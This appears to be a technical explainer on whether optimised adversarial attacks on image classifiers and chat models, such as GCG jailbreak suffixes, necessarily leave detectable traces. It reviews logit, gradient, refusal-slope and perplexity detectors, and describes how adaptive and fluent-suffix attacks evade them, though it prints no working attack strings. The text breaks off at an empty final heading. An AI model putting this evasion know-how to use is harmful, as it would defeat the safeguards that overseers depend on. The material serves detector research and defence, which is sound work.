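# Do optimisation-based attacks on AI models necessarily leave traces of their objective?

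## Optimised attacks, traces and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that an AI model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Examples include a photograph that an image classifier mislabels and a request that a chatbot answers although its developers trained it to refuse. Some attackers make these inputs by hand. Others use an optimiser, a program that tries many small changes, measures how far each one moves the model towards the output the attacker wants, and keeps the changes that help. The quantity the optimiser raises or lowers is the attack's objective.

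An attacker who optimises a photograph chooses each altered pixel's value for its effect on a particular number in a particular model, whereas an ordinary photograph doesn't depend on the classifier that later labels it, so it is natural to expect a visible or measurable difference. A trace is a measurable property that is more common in optimised inputs than in ordinary ones. A detector is a program that computes such a property and flags the inputs in which it is unusually strong. Researchers have proposed traces in the model's outputs, the wording of prompts, the fine detail of images and the model's internal computations. It is much less clear whether an optimised input has to carry any of these traces, or whether they are by-products of the particular optimisers that researchers tested.

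### The attack as an optimisation problem

To turn an attack into an optimisation problem, the attacker needs a model, an objective, a limit on the allowed changes, and a search procedure. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual limit for images, which is that the altered image x′ must lie within a small distance ε of the original x. Under one common choice of distance, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Other fields need other limits. For example, an attacker may change a malicious program a great deal, as long as it still does its damage.

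The standard image attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ in S.

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, y the correct label and S the set of allowed changes. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. PGD computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest, and takes a short step that way. If the step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the image back to the nearest allowed point (the "projection"). It then repeats the process.

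Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at almost the same loss, but their solutions lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. A single photograph therefore has a great many adversarial versions that are mostly dissimilar but work about equally well, and a detector has to recognise them all.

Text is harder to attack because a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the forbidden request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the search may change freely. The objective is to maximise the probability that the model's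 reply opens with an agreement such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The idea is that a model that starts this way will usually go on to comply. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, tries a sample of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats.

The method drew out 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open chat model of the time. Newer models resist it better. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) got harmful answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on only 4.0% of a standard set of harmful requests. However, they kept the search short to save computing time.

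The opening phrase is only a loose proxy for what the attacker wants. *AdvPrefix* (2024) reports that GCG suffixes that score better on this objective avoid outright refusals but still fail more than 80% of the time, because a reply can open with "Sure" and then trail off or answer a different question. Tan and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 62.6% of the time when a stronger model judged whether the reply was harmful. A defender who could read the objective from a suffix would therefore learn what the suffix was optimised for, but would still have to guess the attacker's purpose.

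### Three things called a trace

Papers on detection use words like "trace" and "signature" for signs of quite different things. Some are signs that an optimiser produced the input. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) measures a language model's uncertainty about each next token in a prompt. This uncertainty often rises when the model reaches an optimised suffix, and then stays high. The rise is an optimiser trace, meaning a sign of how the text was produced. A suffix could carry it whether or not the attack succeeded.

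An effect trace is a sign that the attack is working on the model. Chat models that refuse harmful requests tend to represent refusal as a direction in their activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of detectors that read these activations, treats suppressing that direction as necessary for an attack to make the model comply. A prompt written by a person might also suppress it, so an effect trace does not show whether anyone ran an optimiser.

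The last kind is a target trace, a sign of which outcome the attacker chose. For GCG, the target is the opening phrase of the model's reply. If a defender could tell from the suffix alone that it favours "Sure, here is" over every other reply, they would have recovered the objective. Sometimes the model's output reveals the target. In one test, Zou and colleagues made the target a complete harmful string, and the model produced exactly that string in 88 of 100 attempts, but by then the attack had already succeeded.

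An attack prompt can be easy to detect from its text but hard to detect from the model's activations. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on a family of suffix attacks known as SAA, with each threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. A simple detector that looks for stretches of improbable text flagged every SAA prompt on three of the four models. MTK, a detector that reads activations, flagged 11% of them on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3. In a larger set built on the same pattern, MTK flagged under 1% of the prompts on Llama-3 with the suffix and 97% when the researchers removed it, which shows that the suffix was hiding the prompts from MTK.

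### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The entropy detector of Alshaalan and Rodrigues reaches 0.88 on Llama-2-7B.

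A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose that every attack in some family scores just above the 93rd percentile of ordinary prompts. A random attack then scores higher than a random ordinary prompt about 93% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.93, yet a threshold at the 95th percentile misses the whole family. Something close to this happened with MTK and the SAA prompts on Llama-2, where Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 but a TPR of only 11%. When they loosened the threshold so that it flagged 7.6% of ordinary prompts instead of 5.4%, the TPR rose to 100%. At a stricter FPR of 1%, none of the detectors that use model internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average over twelve attack families, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already advised researchers to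 report the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

The FPR also depends on which ordinary inputs the researchers used to set the threshold. With thresholds set to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

Low false positive rates matter because attacks are rare. If a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 900 attacks and 9,990 prompts that aren't attacks.

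| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flagged prompts, 900 are attacks, or about 8%, so a reviewer will find eleven harmless prompts for each attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same arithmetic for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. At a small installation with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each touching about ten records, the software needs an FPR of around 1 in 100,000. Even at that rate, and with nothing missed, a third of its alarms are false.

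The frequency of optimised attacks in practice is uncertain. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite logs from large deployments in which 3% to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. If 3% of inputs were attacks, about three quarters of the flags in the example would be correct. But the toxic or unsafe category includes every abusive or risky message, and optimised prompts are presumably a small part of it.

Deployed systems reach FPRs much lower than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse). Over a month, the system flagged 0.05% of real queries to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so the FPR can hardly be higher than 0.05%. In the example, such a rate would cut the false alarms from 9,990 to about 500.

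### What "necessarily" means

All of these measures describe averages over some collection of attacks, but a necessary trace must appear in every successful attack. Let A be the set of inputs that stay within the attacker's limit and achieve the attacker's goal on a given model. Let P be the set of inputs that a given detector passes. The detector's trace is necessary if A and P have no inputs in common, because every successful attack then shows the trace strongly enough to be detected. If they share even one input, an attack can succeed without showing the trace that strongly.

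The definition must require P to contain nearly all ordinary inputs, which is the same as requiring a low FPR. Otherwise, a detector that flags everything would have an empty P and make any trace "necessary". Whether a trace is necessary also depends on the model, the goal, the limit on allowed changes and the detector's threshold, since a tighter limit shrinks A and a stricter threshold shrinks P.

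Most published detection rates come from static attacks, which are made without regard to the detector later tested on them. Suppose a detector flags 99% of the suffixes that GCG finds. GCG's objective does not include the detector, so the search did not favour suffixes that pass it. The 99% therefore applies only to the parts of A that GCG tends to reach. Other parts of A could still lie inside P, and the PGD restarts suggest that A can be large and varied. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the weakness of testing by sampling with a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an adversary looks for it directly. They call success against static attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and also warn that some defences only spoil the gradients that a search relies on, so the usual attacks fail while the set of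 adversarial inputs stays as large as before.

Static attacks can show that a trace is avoidable, because a single input that succeeds without being detected is enough. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), an attack on LLaMA3-8B succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests, and the paper's own detector flagged none of them. The paper calls the attack adaptive, but the attacker targeted only the model's tendency to refuse and ignored the detector's score.

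*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the agreed limits. The attacker may know the detector completely or know only its general design. Carlini and Wagner tested both cases and defeated all ten of the image detectors they examined. The assumption that the attacker knows about the defence follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

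A detector can do well in static tests and still fail against an adaptive attack. HiddenDetect, another detector that reads activations, had an average AUROC of 0.930 on Vicuna in the static tests of Tehabsim and colleagues. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), the paper that introduced MTK, tested HiddenDetect against an adaptive attack. On Vicuna, 90% of the attempts both drew a harmful answer and passed the detector, and on Llama-2, 78% did. These attempts are in the overlap of A and P, so a successful attack does not necessarily leave a trace that HiddenDetect can detect.

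JBShield, another detector of this type, was reported to hold attacks to a 0% success rate. *Revisiting JBShield* raised that to as much as 53.4% with an adaptive attack. The paper also proposes a replacement, designed so that suppressing refusal should also disturb the activation pattern of harmless inputs, which the attacker needs to preserve. The strongest adaptive attack on this detector succeeded 7% of the time, at 13 times the compute. If the attacker's two aims conflicted completely, A and P would be disjoint and no attack would succeed. The 7% success rate shows that they still overlap, though the overlap is evidently hard to reach.

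Even if an adaptive attack never succeeds against a detector, the attack may have been poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although the developers had already attempted adaptive tests of their own. Each defence needed an attack fitted to its design, because no single strategy would have worked on all of them. A detector that has survived one adaptive test has passed a harder test than a static one, but only a proof could show that attacks necessarily leave the trace it detects.

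## Traces in the model's output scores and gradients

A trace is most likely to be necessary if it follows from the attack's objective. GCG and similar attacks raise the probability that a reply opens with "Sure". The model computes that probability from its logits, the raw scores it gives to every token in its vocabulary. An attack that raises one probability should therefore change the other scores too, in a direction that can be derived with basic calculus.

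### What the objective does to the logits

A model turns its logits l into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ exp(l_k), where the sum runs over all tokens k. The attacker's loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single target token t is −log p_t. It is zero when the model is certain to produce the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. Differentiating the loss with respect to each logit gives

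∂L/∂l_t = p_t − 1 for the target, and ∂L/∂l_i = p_i for every other token.

The first expression is always negative and the second is always positive. An optimiser that lowers the loss moves against the gradient, so if it could adjust the logits directly, it would raise the target's logit and lower every other logit in proportion to its current probability.

Suppose a model responding to a forbidden request has only three possible first tokens: a refusal with logit 4, "Sure" with logit 1, and another token with logit 0.

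| | Refusal | "Sure" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Gradient | 0.936 | −0.953 | 0.017 |
| Logit after one step of size 1 | 3.064 | 1.953 | −0.017 |
| Probability after the step | 0.727 | 0.240 | 0.033 |

Nearly all of the gradient is on the logits for the refusal and "Sure". The third logit hardly changes, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens like it, and the gradient pushes each of their logits down slightly. The step also makes the model's probability distribution over the first token less concentrated than before.

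### Single-Pass Detection

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found both effects in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. After a GCG attack, the logits of the reply's first token shifted downwards, and attacked prompts generally left the model choosing among more candidate tokens than ordinary prompts did. Their detector, SPD, records the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the reply's first five positions. It passes these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a simple classifier trained on attacked and ordinary prompts.

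The tests of SPD used only attacks that had succeeded. These came from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP. AutoDAN evolves readable text to place before the request, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and PAP wraps the request in persuasive language. The ordinary prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and short factual questions from QNLI.

| Share flagged | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
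|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.75% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 95.75% |
| PAIR | not tested | 79.3% |
| PAP (25 prompts) | not tested | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| QNLI | 0% | 11.7% |

OpenAI's interface returns only the five most likely tokens at each position. With only these, SPD caught 85% to 91% of attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and wrongly flagged roughly 10% to 13% of ordinary prompts. The false positive rate also depended on which ordinary prompts were in the classifier's training data. On Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of prompts from a coding dataset that was not in the training data. After the researchers added 200 coding prompts to the training data, it flagged 8.6%.

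### Why the shift is only a tendency

The derivation treats the logits as if the attacker could set them directly, but the attacker changes the prompt. A new token shifts all the logits at once, in a combination determined by the whole network, and the search accepts any combination that lowers the loss. Candogan and colleagues therefore offer the derivation as an intuition and say that it is not a full proof.

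SPD's readings also depend on where the search stops. If it ends with the refusal at logit 1 and "Sure" at logit 4, the three probabilities are the same as at the start, but two of them have swapped tokens. SPD records how large the top probabilities are and ignores which tokens they belong to, so the attacker would have reached the objective without changing SPD's readings at that position.

The direction of the trace can differ between models. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a simpler signal, the probability of the most likely first token, which they call the model's confidence. They expected jailbreaks to lower it. On Llama-2-7B, low confidence was a good sign of an AutoDAN prompt, with an AUROC of 0.887. The AUROC was only 0.171 on Vicuna-7B and 0.047 on Vicuna-13B, which means that AutoDAN prompts nearly always made Vicuna-13B more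 confident than ordinary prompts did. This would be expected if the search had continued past the uncertain middle stage until the model was almost sure to comply. Putting a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before every prompt restored the expected direction, raising the AUROC to 0.796 on Vicuna-7B and 0.937 on Vicuna-13B.

It is also doubtful that SPD detects the objective. GCG and AutoDAN both optimise for a reply that opens with "Sure, here is", so a detector of that objective should catch both. Yet when Candogan and colleagues trained SPD on GCG alone, it caught 98% of GCG prompts on Vicuna and none of the AutoDAN prompts. Trained on AutoDAN alone, it caught 98.5% of AutoDAN prompts and no GCG prompts, so each search method seems to leave its own pattern.

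In another experiment, Vicuna was asked ordinary questions with an added instruction to start the answer with "Sure, here is", and 96.5% of the replies did so. SPD flagged 0.5% of these prompts, compared with 11.8% without the instruction, and the first token's scores shifted in the opposite direction to the shift that attacks cause. If SPD were detecting the target, it should have flagged more prompts with the instruction than without it.

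Low confidence also doesn't require an optimiser. The Cipher jailbreak encodes the request using a fixed template, without any search. Chen and colleagues detected it on Llama-2-7B from first-token confidence with an AUROC of 0.964. They explain that jailbreaks leave a model uncertain how to respond, for instance because following instructions conflicts with refusing harmful ones. On that account, the signal is an effect trace. *SelfGrader* (2026) uses logits more directly, judging the query itself from the scores that the model gives to number tokens.

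The two groups also ran adaptive attacks, with opposite results. Candogan and colleagues gave GCG a second aim, to keep the output probabilities close to the average for ordinary prompts. On Llama 2 this attack never succeeded within 500 steps, whereas plain GCG usually needed 20 to 300. They suspect that the two aims conflict. But individual ordinary prompts lay between 0.03 and 0.62 from that average on the measure they used, and plain GCG attacks lay between 0.2 and 0.5, which is already within the ordinary range. The adaptive attack's failure is weak evidence that SPD is hard to evade, because the attack had to meet a condition that SPD doesn't impose.

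Chen and colleagues instead ran GCG with their detector's modifications in place. On Vicuna-7B this lowered the AUROC to 0.476, slightly worse than guessing, compared with about 0.80 against ordinary AutoDAN. This is unsurprising because the detector looks for low confidence, so a very high probability of "Sure" both serves the attack and avoids detection. Attacks prepared this way on other models and then tried on Vicuna were still easy to detect (AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90), so the attacker apparently needs access to the target model.

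### Gradient consistency around attacked images

For images, the closest equivalent is a trace in the network's gradients. An old explanation of adversarial examples is that attacks exploit regions where a network is almost linear, so that many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that a network should then be more linear around an attacked image than around an ordinary one. This can be measured by comparing gradients. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so if the network is nearly linear around an image x, its gradients at x and at neighbouring images should point in nearly the same direction.

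Neighbours made with random noise gave no stable pattern, so the detector makes them by attacking the image it is examining. It takes six steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), a forerunner of PGD, and computes the network's gradients at the starting image and after each step. It then compares every pair of these seven gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On an ordinary photograph, the six steps begin a new attack and the early gradients point in different directions, whereas on an image already attacked with PGD, the steps continue the old attack and the gradients point in similar directions from the start. Zhou and Patel summarise the resulting grid of similarities in two numbers and give them to a support vector machine, which they trained on 50 images and their BIM-attacked copies.

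They tested it on five attacks of the PGD family. The limit on how much an attack could change a pixel ranged from 2 to 16 steps on the usual scale of 255. The table gives average detection rates for a defender who knows that limit. The false positive rate was never above 2%.

| Network and images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 0% | 0% | 35.4% | 80.4% |
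| ResNet-152, photographs (ImageNet) | 0% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 76.3% |
| Swin Transformer, photographs (ImageNet) | 2.6% | 10.2% | 55.5% | 84.7% |

Changes of only 2/255 were enough to reduce ResNet-152's accuracy to zero, and the detector flagged none of these attacks. An attack of exactly the kind the detector was built for can therefore succeed without leaving a trace that the detector picks up. When the defender didn't know the limit, the average detection rate across the four sizes was between 25% and 40%.

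The trace is also specific to one family of attacks, because the detector's six steps have to match the steps the attacker took. Zhou and Patel list five conditions. The attack must take many small projected steps, use the gradient of the network under attack, and obey the same kind of distance limit as the detector. The attack and the detector must also use the same loss function, and the detector's label must be related to the attacker's.

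When an attack broke these conditions, detection usually failed. The detector flagged three other gradient-based attacks, which use different losses, at rates of 0.8% to 2.5%, about the same as for ordinary images. It flagged two attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs only slightly more often, at 1.6% to 4.7%. It rarely detected even BIM on the two ImageNet networks when the researchers measured the attacker's changes by total squared difference instead of by the largest change to any pixel. Adjusting the detector's steps to match could restore the trace, but a defender would have to know or guess which adjustment to make.

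The detector is narrow, but its detections are informative. It doesn't know the correct label, so it uses the class that the network considers least likely, on the assumption that a PGD attack pushes the correct label to the bottom of the ranking. When the detector fires, the defender can therefore infer that the attacker's objective was to raise the cross-entropy loss for that class. Zhou and Patel checked this by replacing the network's answer with the least likely class whenever the detector fired. For changes of 16/255, this restored Swin Transformer's accuracy from 0% to 79%. It restored almost nothing on ResNet-152 (0.2%), because the least likely class was related to the correct one but not the same.

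Zhou and Patel did not run an adaptive attack. They argue that one would take too much memory, because suppressing gradient similarity directly would require at least seven matrices of second derivatives, each taking 84.4 GiB for a standard ImageNet picture. They also note that an attacker could avoid this requirement by choosing a method that breaks one of the five conditions. It is also nearly impossible to separate ordinary from attacked images by gradient similarity in networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, because those networks behave almost linearly around every image.

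### GradSafe and the gradient of "Sure"

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the same kind of loss that GCG minimises. It then takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which describes how the model would have to change to make that reply more likely. If the prompt asks for fake news, the model would have to unlearn some of its refusal training, which it wouldn't need to do for a cake recipe. The changes needed for different unsafe prompts should therefore be similar.

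To find where the resemblance is strongest, the researchers divided the gradient of Llama-2-7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns. They kept those in which the gradients of two unsafe example prompts were similar to each other and different from those of two safe ones. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and the unsafe examples' gradient across the rows and columns they kept. By the formulas above, the gradient shrinks towards zero as "Sure" becomes certain, so a successful suffix would make it very small. But cosine similarity ignores size, and a small gradient can still point in the unsafe direction.

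GradSafe's original tests measured how well it detects unsafe requests in general. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that annotators labelled for toxicity, it detected 67% of the unsafe prompts, and 75% of its alarms were correct. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that models often mistake for unsafe, it detected 95% of the unsafe prompts, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Neither dataset is a collection of optimised attacks, so these results can't show that GradSafe detects optimisation.

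Two further experiments suggest that GradSafe detects the model's trained reaction to a harmful request. Both measured the area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest, where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing would score about 0.44. GradSafe scored 0.936 with "Sure" as the paired reply and 0.914 with "I'm Sorry", so the signal doesn't depend on the particular opening that GCG attacks aim for. But it scored only 0.574 on the version of Llama 2 without safety training.

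If so, GradSafe should work about equally well on optimised and handwritten jailbreaks, and comparisons by Chen and colleagues are consistent with that. On Vicuna-7B, its AUROC was 0.789 for AutoDAN prompts and 0.788 for a set of handwritten ones. It did better on the handwritten set with Llama-2-7B and on AutoDAN with Vicuna-13B.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, where an attack succeeds without an openly harmful request. In Crescendo, an automated attack, a second model begins with innocent questions and narrows the conversation step by step until the model under attack supplies the harmful content. The researchers compared 149 successful Crescendo conversations with Llama 3.1 8B to real chats from WildChat. When GradSafe scored each user message separately and kept the highest score, its AUROC was 0.502.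 When it scored three messages at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.305, which means it generally rated the attacks as safer than the real chats.

The attack software crashed in 51 further runs, and the researchers' records of these contain only the original harmful request. Adding them to the 149 conversations raised the AUROC from 0.502 to 0.586. Since the AUROC is an average over attacks, the 51 bare requests alone must have scored about 0.83. GradSafe was therefore fairly good at detecting harmful requests with no attack added, but no better than chance at detecting attacks that worked.

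The same study found that earlier results had depended on easy comparisons. GradSafe distinguished 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from synthetic harmless chats, on topics such as cooking and travel, with an AUROC of 0.98. With real harmless chats, the AUROC fell to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, no setting achieved an AUROC above 0.59.

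*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes some of GradSafe's errors to "directional bias" in cosine similarity, so its method ignores the sign of the similarity. This may improve accuracy, but the detector still compares prompts with known unsafe requests. An attacker can also suppress GradSafe's score by targeting it, as an adaptive attack in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* did.

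### Gradient Cuff and the slope of refusal

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a borderline prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) defines a prompt's refusal loss as the probability that the model does *not* refuse it, and estimates this by sampling ten replies and checking them for phrases typical of refusals.

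The detector first rejects any prompt that the model refuses more than half the time. For the rest, it shifts the prompt's embedding (the vectors that represent its words inside the model) slightly in ten random directions, samples ten replies for each and estimates how steeply the refusal loss changes. It treats a steep slope as a sign of an attack. This probably works because a jailbreak often succeeds only narrowly, so a small disturbance can bring the refusal back, whereas the same disturbance is unlikely to make the model refuse an ordinary question about cooking. Checking each prompt takes up to 110 replies.

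Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack. Two of them, translating the request into another language and writing it in Base64, involve no optimisation. On average, Gradient Cuff rejected 88.3% of the attack prompts on Llama-2-7B and 74.3% on Vicuna-7B, with false positive rates of 2.2% and 3.4%. The first step alone rejected 69.8% on Llama-2. So most of the detections on Llama-2 were of prompts that the model already refused more often than not, which are poor evidence about the traces of successful attacks. The first step caught only 29.6% on Vicuna, so the slope contributed more there.

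The slope is an effect trace. It indicates that the model is close to refusing but gives no information about which reply the attacker wanted.

The researchers also adapted three attacks to their detector. Adapting GCG made almost no difference, and Gradient Cuff still rejected 98.6% of its prompts on Llama-2 and 88.0% on Vicuna. But GCG relies on gradients, and the refusal loss has no exact gradient because it depends on counting refusals in sampled text. Carlini and colleagues warned that a gradient-based attack may fail against this sort of defence only because it lacks a usable gradient. PAIR uses only the model's replies, and its adaptive version reduced the rejection rate on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%, although the rate on Llama-2 stayed at about 77%.

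## Improbable text: perplexity and token entropy

Besides output scores and gradients, which show how the attacked model reacts to a prompt, a defender can examine the wording of the prompt itself. GCG suffixes look strange even to a person, because they consist of word fragments, bits of code and stray punctuation that form no sentence. A defender can measure this strangeness with a language model, which assigns a probability to every token of any text.

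### Why the search produces gibberish

GCG's loss is −log p(target | request + suffix), which depends on how likely the target reply is but not on how likely the suffix is. A readable suffix therefore has no advantage in the search over an unreadable one that makes the target equally likely.

The search then tends to end on an unreadable string, because unreadable strings far outnumber readable ones. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. If 50 of those tokens would read naturally at each position, about 10^34 suffixes would be readable, or one in 10^56. GCG also swaps one token at a time. A swap that helps the attack will usually break the grammar of the words around it, and the objective does not reward later swaps that repair the grammar.

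This only explains a tendency. Even 10^34 is an enormous number of strings, and some of them may work perfectly well as attacks.

### Perplexity of a prompt and of a window

The usual measure of improbable text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens x_1 to x_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ).

A token's loss is −log p, so perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

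Suppose a request has 80 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3, and the attacker adds a 20-token suffix with an average loss of 9.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 80 | 3 | 20 |
| Suffix | 20 | 9 | 8,100 |
| Whole prompt | 100 | 4.2 | 67 |

The suffix is very improbable, but averaging over the whole prompt hides most of this. Windowed perplexity avoids the problem by cutting the prompt into short stretches, scoring each separately and keeping the highest score. But a window that covers ten tokens of the request and ten of the suffix has an average loss of 6 and a perplexity of only about 400, so the score depends on where the windows fall. Shorter windows reduce this blurring, but they also let a single rare name or typo in a harmless prompt set off the detector.

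Two groups studied perplexity filters in 2023, within about two months of the GCG paper. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas found in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* that GCG suffixes raised a prompt's perplexity. According to Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, they proposed detecting attacks from perplexity and prompt length together. Neel Jain and colleagues tested a filter that uses the attacked model to compute perplexity in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

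Such filters did well against plain GCG, partly because the test prompts were short. In the example above, the whole prompt would reach a perplexity of 1,000 only if the suffix made up about 65% of its tokens. A 20-token suffix can come close to that share when the request is a single sentence, as standard test requests often are, but not when the prompt is several paragraphs long.

### GCG strings and fluent suffixes

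*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) later measured how extreme the perplexity of GCG's strings is. It compared them with random characters and with suffixes from its own search, which considers only tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. The table gives perplexities averaged over three Qwen models.

| Suffix | Perplexity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, made for Qwen | 689,161 | 19 |
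| GCG, made for Llama | 29,885 | 22 |
| GCG, made for Gemma | 18,204 | 34 |
| Random characters | 871 | 85 |
| Five fluent suffixes | 18 to 42 | 24 to 60 |

Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave each one equal probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The GCG suffix made for Qwen has a perplexity more than four times as high, so its tokens are less probable, on average, than if every token were equally likely.

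Random characters are just as unreadable but have far lower perplexity, probably because a model predicts more random characters after the first few, and only around a hundred characters are common. Perplexity therefore measures how badly a model predicts a text, which is not quite the same as how little sense the text makes.

Li and Liu then rejected every prompt with an overall perplexity above 1,000, a threshold they took from Alon and Kamfonas. They tried eight suffixes of each kind on each request and counted a success if any of the eight produced a relevant, compliant answer. They averaged the results over 13 models.

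| Suffixes | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| Fluent search | 76.9% | 76.0% |

All three kinds of suffix ended in an agreeable phrase, which explains why random characters did so well on weakly trained models. The filter stopped almost all the GCG attacks and hardly affected the other two kinds. Its performance also depended on the model that computed the perplexity. With GPT-2, a much older model, 13.9% of the GCG attacks still got through.

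A stricter threshold would not solve this, because the fluent suffixes are no less probable than ordinary requests. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, measured perplexities from about 5.6 to 320 for the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, with no suffix attached. A threshold low enough to stop a suffix with a perplexity of 42 would also reject many plainly worded requests, and presumably many harmless questions. Some of Li and Liu's other suffixes were less fluent, with typical perplexities of 720 and 3,086. Measuring perplexity in a window over the suffix might catch those, but Li and Liu did not test this.

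Other methods produce fluent text in other ways:

- AutoDAN, in the version by Sicheng Zhu and colleagues, writes a suffix from left to right. It judges each new token both by its effect on the target and by how readable it leaves the text.
- The AutoDAN in the section on output scores is a different method, a genetic search by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues.
- AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write suffixes.
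- BEAST extends several candidate suffixes in parallel and keeps the most promising.

Zhu's AutoDAN adds a second term to the objective, while Li and Liu's search keeps the objective unchanged and restricts which tokens can be chosen. Either change can remove the high perplexity, though the attack may then take more computing time or succeed less often.

### The "purple" test

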